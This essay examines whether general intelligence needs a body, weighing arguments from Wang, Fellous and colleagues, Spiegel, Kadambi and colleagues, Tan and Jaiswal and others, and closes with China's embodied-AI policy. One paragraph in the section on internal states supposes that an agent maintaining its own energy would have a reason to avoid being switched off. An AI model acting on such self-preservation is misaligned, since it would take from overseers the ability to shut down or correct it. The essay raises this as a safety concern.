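Pei Wang, who designed NARS, defines grounding differently. He considers a system grounded if its experience shapes what its terms mean to it. He thinks that traditional symbolic systems are ungrounded, whatever sensors they have, because their behaviour hardly depends on their experience. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he points out that every running program already has a body, its hardware, and some way of exchanging signals with its surroundings. By his standard, a NARS that only ever receives sentences in its formal language is both grounded and embodied. Systems with different sensors would form different concepts, and no system's concepts would be the objectively correct ones.

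This is hard to reconcile with Harnad's dictionary example. Someone who reads a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary also has experience, and it shapes how they relate the words to each other, but they still don't know which word means "horse". Wang's standard is more convincing when the system's input includes the results of its own actions, as in ONA's game of Pong, where the term "ball left" helps ONA hit the ball and using it wrongly makes ONA miss. Wang's position is then close to that of Ma and Narayanan, who also want a system to act and get consistent feedback.

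### Every known example has a body

Fellous and colleagues, whose paper came out of a workshop in August 2025, base their hypothesis that embodiment is necessary mainly on the examples we have:

1. The only general intelligences that everyone agrees on are people and perhaps some other animals.
2. All of them have bodies.
3. Therefore, general intelligence probably requires a body.

They add that the complex behaviour of animals such as octopuses and chimpanzees is evolutionarily continuous with the more advanced behaviour of people. They call humans and animals "proofs by existence" that embodiment may play a crucial role. But the existence of intelligent animals proves only that a system with a body can be intelligent, and leaves open whether one without a body can be.

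The examples also have a common origin. Evolution works on organisms that survive and reproduce, so everything it produces has a body. Let $E$ be the observation that every intelligence in nature has one. Then

$$P(E \mid \text{a body is necessary}) = P(E \mid \text{a body is not necessary}) = 1$$

That all known intelligent animals have bodies is not evidence that general intelligence needs one, because animals would have bodies either way. By Bayes' rule, an observation that is equally likely under two hypotheses does not favor either. They are also all carbon-based and have parents, so the same argument would imply that general intelligence requires carbon and parents.

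Bakshi describes this problem as working from a sample of one, and he proposes a test to deal with it. A property counts as a requirement only if a system without it couldn't become competent in some substantial class of domains. It isn't enough that people have the property. A body may pass this test if physical tasks count as a domain, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 make it hard to argue that abstract reasoning requires one.

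The neuroscientist Blake Richards, one of the workshop's participants, compares brains and AI systems to birds and aeroplanes, which both have to contend with lift and friction. He uses the comparison to argue that neuroscientists and AI researchers should learn from each other, but it also clarifies the dispute about bodies. Every flying animal flaps its wings, although flight requires only lift. We can't tell from natural examples alone whether a body is necessary for intelligence, as lift is for flight, or is a feature that intelligence could do without, like flapping.

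Another participant, the biologist Bing Brunton, makes a stronger argument by describing a mechanism instead of listing examples. The brain receives all its input through the body and can affect the world only through it. The two evolved together, and the body's mechanics make it easier for the brain to control. This is a good reason to expect that engineers can learn from animals how to build robots. It doesn't rule out intelligence in a system with other inputs and outputs, and Brunton says only that embodied systems "may be a necessary path".

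Fellous and colleagues also suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and that embodiment may be the key to "actual" general intelligence. If the two differ in what a system can do, researchers should be able to test for the difference. Otherwise, "actual" may mean little more than "with a body", which would make the conclusion true by definition.

### Concepts built from bodily experience

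People say that prices rise, although nothing moves upwards, and that they grasp an idea, although their hands stay still. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson think that such expressions reveal how people form abstract concepts. Bakshi summarizes their view as the claim that people construct these concepts from bodily experience through systematic metaphors. Turned into an argument about AI, it goes like this:

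1. People build their abstract concepts out of bodily experience.
2. General intelligence requires abstract concepts.
3. Therefore, a system without bodily experience can't have general intelligence.

Even if human thought depends on the senses, it doesn't follow that thought in every possible system does. Chalmers notes that even Aristotle and Aquinas, who held that human thought depends on the senses, believed that angels could think without them. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argues that all human concepts, including mathematical ones, have a sensory basis, but he too allows that AI systems might have concepts without a sensory basis.

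The claim about people is also disputed. Chalmers says the current consensus is that people use both sensory and non-sensory representations. He also says the evidence strongly favours the non-sensory kind for abstract subjects such as mathematics. The studies of people born blind or without arms also count against any simple version of the claim, because these people understand colours they have never seen and hand actions they have never performed.

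Even if Lakoff and Johnson are right about people, a language model doesn't have to build the metaphors from scratch. If people think of quantity in terms of height, they have left traces in millions of sentences about rising prices and falling temperatures. Chalmers cites studies by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and colleagues which suggest that a model trained on text about colours or directions arranges them internally in nearly the same pattern as a model that also receives images. So somebody may have needed a body to form these concepts originally, but later learners may be able to get much of their structure from text.

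### Text and images without physical understanding

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral candidate at Brown University, aims his argument at models that already have more than text. His essay, The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), can be put like this:

1. A general intelligence must be able to solve physical problems, such as untying a knot, and for this it needs an understanding of how the physical world works.
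2. Models that learn by predicting text can often succeed through shortcuts, without such an understanding.
3. Joining text, image and action models together doesn't supply what is missing.
4. Therefore, developers should build AI around embodied interaction with an environment.

Spiegel illustrates a possible shortcut with the sentence "The fridge is in the apple." People reject it because they know that fridges are bigger than apples. A model with no knowledge of size could also reject it by learning a very detailed grammar in which "the fridge" belongs to a class of phrases that never come before "is in the apple".

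He also discusses a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers could work out the position on the board from the network's internal activations, which seemed to show that it had learned a model of the game. A later analysis found that it relied on rules such as "if B4 hasn't come up before A4, then B4 is empty", which don't hold in every game. Othello is also an easy case because the list of moves completely determines the board, whereas any description of a kitchen leaves out some of its state.

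Shortcuts fail in unfamiliar situations, so Spiegel's explanation becomes less plausible as models succeed at longer and more varied tasks. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that reliably reaches distant goals must contain predictions about its surroundings, which also weakens Spiegel's explanation. Spiegel also objects that models trained on human writing and images copy people's concepts instead of learning to form new ones. However, one model used algebraic number theory on a geometry problem where mathematicians hadn't expected it to matter. This is some evidence against the objection, although a new connection between old concepts isn't quite a new concept.

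The evidence from physical tasks is mixed. Spiegel predicted that combining modalities would not, in the near term, produce a human-level system capable of things like sensorimotor reasoning. The robot model $\pi_{0.7}$ combines modalities in this way and is still far from human-level, so it doesn't refute his prediction. However, its success at folding shirts with the UR5e arms shows that the approach can get further than he suggests in his essay. But the model needed recordings of robot movements, which supports his view that text and images alone are not enough.

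Chalmers notes that the version of GPT-4 that could process images did about as well on written exams as the version that couldn't. He thinks this is because text already contains most of what the images would have added, whereas Spiegel would take it as a sign that adding images doesn't bring real understanding. Chalmers argues that a powerful text-only model trained on detailed enough descriptions of every training image should do as well on written questions as a model that receives the images. He grants that the model with images might gain sensory concepts, but doesn't expect these to improve its answers.

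It is still unclear how much images help models even with knowledge about the senses. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues compare models with and without vision, using their own benchmark of more than 1,700 questions about sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and internal bodily sensations.

Paolo and colleagues object instead that current models don't care about the truth. They see false but plausible answers, and the difficulty of aligning models with what people want, as symptoms of this. They argue that an agent that had to maintain itself in the real world would learn to value the truth, because false beliefs would harm it. Like Silver and Sutton, they also object that language models don't keep learning from experience.

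Paolo and colleagues consider the software that chooses what people see on social media more embodied than a language model, because it has a goal of its own, keeping users engaged, and learns almost entirely from how they react. This suggests that the quality they value is learning from consequences, which doesn't require arms or legs. The example also casts doubt on the link between such learning and truth, since the software learns how to hold people's attention whether or not the posts are true. Paolo and colleagues also warn that it can encourage addictive behaviour.

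### Hunger, fatigue and other internal states

Robots have cameras and motors, but they don't get hungry. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, distinguish external embodiment, which is interaction with the outside world, from internal embodiment, which means continuously keeping track of one's own internal state and regulating it. They argue that AI developers have neglected the internal kind. The journal *Neuron* published the paper in April 2026. Its argument is roughly this:

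1. In people, internal states such as hunger, temperature and fatigue shape attention, memory, emotion and empathy.
2. Current AI models have no lasting internal states that they must keep within limits.
3. Without such states, models can't get from associating words to generalising as people do and caring about others.
4. Therefore, AI needs internal as well as external embodiment.

Kadambi and colleagues' main example of a task that models fail is recognising a person from about a dozen dots that mark the joints of the body. Gemini 2.0 described such a picture as a constellation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised an upright figure but made errors when the picture was turned by 20 degrees. These models are now old, and Kadambi and colleagues expected more training to fix many such failures.

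This failure also probably has little to do with lacking a body. Kadambi and colleagues attribute the human ability to people's long experience of moving their own bodies. But they note in their glossary that even newborns, who have had very little practice at moving, can make out a human body in the dots. People born without arms also recognise arm actions in clear displays of this kind as well as anyone else. An inherited ability to see other people would explain both facts better. None of this involves hunger or temperature, so it is weak evidence for internal embodiment in particular.

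Ma and Narayanan reply to arguments of this type that staying alive is a difficult goal an organism has to pursue for a long time in a changing environment. They say organisms need intelligence because this goal is hard, and that another sufficiently hard goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment could also require intelligence. They cite an argument by Silver, Sutton and others that maximizing a rich enough reward is all that intelligence requires, and add that the reward must be grounded in real usefulness.

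The tests that Kadambi and colleagues propose seem to support this reply. One requires a model to keep variables such as energy and temperature stable while pursuing another goal. For example, an agent might start with 100 units of energy, spend 10 on each task and regain 30 from each rest, with the run ending if its energy reaches zero. An agent that never rests finishes ten tasks, while one that rests after every three can continue indefinitely and finishes 75 tasks in 100 steps. The second agent has learned to look after an internal state, and the whole test can run on a server. McNulty (2026) reports in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* that Kadambi and colleagues agree that AI doesn't have to replicate human neurobiology, and that they want better simulation of what internal states do.

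Someone could object that a number called "energy" is not hunger, because nothing is at stake for the program. If this means that the program doesn't feel anything, it may well be true, but it is a claim about consciousness, not about what the program can learn to do. If it means that nothing bad can happen to the program, developers can change that by making it stop for good when its energy runs out.

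Kadambi and colleagues also think that internal states would make AI safer. In a UCLA Health release, Kadambi compares the human body to a "built-in safety system" that registers when someone is uncertain or exhausted. The paper cites work in which reinforcement learning agents helped each other only when their internal states were linked, so that one agent's bad condition affected the other. But an agent that wants to keep its own energy up has a reason to avoid being switched off, and people are not reliably kind when their own survival is at stake. A need for self-preservation could therefore make AI less safe unless its designers also dealt with this problem.

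### Physical work as part of the definition

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, make an argument that depends less on how minds work than on what people would accept as general intelligence:

1. A general intelligence can do the wide range of things that people do.
2. People cook, clean, repair cars and find their way around cities.
3. Doing these things requires a body.
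4. Therefore, general intelligence requires a body.

Spiegel begins his essay with a similar definition. If general intelligence is defined in physical terms, the argument is valid, and there is little to dispute except the definition.

Tan and Jaiswal consider the objection that moving around and handling objects are matters for robotics, while general intelligence is about learning, planning and reasoning. They answer that one could use the same argument to remove vision and language from the definition, until only abstract reasoning was left. They also argue that planning can't be separated from physical facts. To plan a route for a robot, a system has to know whether the robot fits under a doorway and whether the floor can bear its weight.

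Their point about planning shows that a planner needs physical knowledge, which is different from needing a body. An architect can calculate what a floor will bear without standing on it. Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans for robots although it produces only text. The comparison with vision and language is stronger, because any line between general intelligence and mere equipment is partly arbitrary. But we do draw such a line for people. Someone who becomes paralysed from the neck down can no longer make coffee, and nobody concludes that they have lost their general intelligence. (This doesn't show that they could have developed it without ever moving.)

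Tan and Jaiswal have a second reason for insisting on robots. There is no agreed test for AGI, so judging whether a system has achieved it depends on what experts find convincing. They predicted that most experts would not be fully convinced until a system had controlled a robot in the real world for a long period, outside a controlled setting. The real world is unpredictable, keeps changing while the system decides what to do, and can't be reset, so success there would be hard to fake. This is a good argument for testing AI with robots, but it doesn't show that general intelligence needs a body, because a system could have general intelligence before anyone had found a convincing way to demonstrate it.

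### How much depends on the choice of words

A large part of this dispute depends on how people define "general intelligence" and "body" rather than on evidence. The table shows how different definitions affect the claim that general intelligence requires a body.

| What counts as a body | General intelligence covers cognitive tasks only | General intelligence includes physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
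| A physical body with sensors and motors | Open, but the mathematical results count against it | True for doing the tasks, open for learning them |
| A simulated body as well | Open | A simulated body might be enough for learning, but can't make coffee |
| Anything that senses, acts and learns from the results | Close to true by definition | True, but the system still needs something that can move a cup |

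Some of the researchers who seem to disagree most would build much the same system. Ma and Narayanan's money-making program has a body by the standard that Paolo and colleagues apply to their network router. Both groups want a system that perceives, acts and learns from the results, but they disagree about whether to call this embodiment.

The meaning of "AGI" has also changed. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist who also took part in the workshop behind Fellous and colleagues' paper, writes that in the 2000s the term meant a machine that could learn new tasks and adapt to new situations as people do. By the 2020s it had come to mean a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. He thinks researchers should retire the term and treat economic automation and human-like cognition as separate goals. In his view, current language models are heading towards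 automation, while human-like cognition also requires continual learning and some form of embodiment for grounding. Two people can therefore give opposite answers about whether AGI needs a body without contradicting each other, if one means automation and the other means human-like cognition.

The most important disagreement that remains once the terms are agreed is whether a system without a body can learn physical intuition, such as how a full cup behaves when it tips. Ma and Narayanan think this is possible in theory, since models have learned about gravity from images alone. But they concede that it would be extremely inefficient and that a body may be the only practical way. They expect that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies. For a laboratory deciding what to build, these practical limits matter more than whether a body is strictly necessary.

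### Who acts on the belief

China's government has made embodied AI a national priority, and many of the country's leading AI scientists describe it as a path to AGI. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces this policy. It contrasts China with the United States and Europe, where many AI scientists and major companies consider large language models the most promising path to AGI.

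In May 2023, Beijing's city government named embodied intelligence as one of several new paths to explore. In October 2024, the National Library of Standards published a guide that grades embodied systems in stages, ending with AGI. The premier's annual report on the government's work first mentioned embodied intelligence in March 2025, and that October the Communist Party's Central Committee listed it among the technologies it wanted to develop faster.

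The scientists whom Hannas and colleagues quote make different claims about embodiment. Tan Tieniu, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, calls embodied intelligence "the only way" for AI to develop sustainably. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, lists three paths to AGI: models that learn from large amounts of data, embodied models and the emulation of brains. He thinks combining large models with the physical world could succeed. Wang Yequan and Sun Aixin write that embodied AI either is an essential pathway to AGI or should be part of its definition. Only the first of these options could turn out to be false, since the second is a decision about how to use the term.

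The policy also has economic motives. Beijing's plan for 2025 to 2027 calls for more than 100 key technologies, about 10,000 robots in use and an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion). A government that wants to automate factories and sell robots would have good reason to adopt such a plan even if it believed that AGI would come from language models alone. Companies can have the same motives. Huawei, where Paolo and colleagues worked when they called for embodied AI, opened a centre for the embodied AI industry in Shenzhen in November 2024. Commercial interest doesn't make their argument wrong, but neither Huawei's investment nor the government's is evidence for it.

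The measures that mention AGI directly are a better sign of what officials believe. They include the grading guide and a list of AGI projects that Shanghai published in April 2025, whose first item is computing infrastructure for training embodied systems. But AGI is a popular label, and even in these measures it may simply help a robotics project get funding. Hannas and colleagues say it is hard to determine how much of this research will speed up progress towards AGI and how much will just produce more capable robots. They also say embodiment won't lead to AGI automatically.
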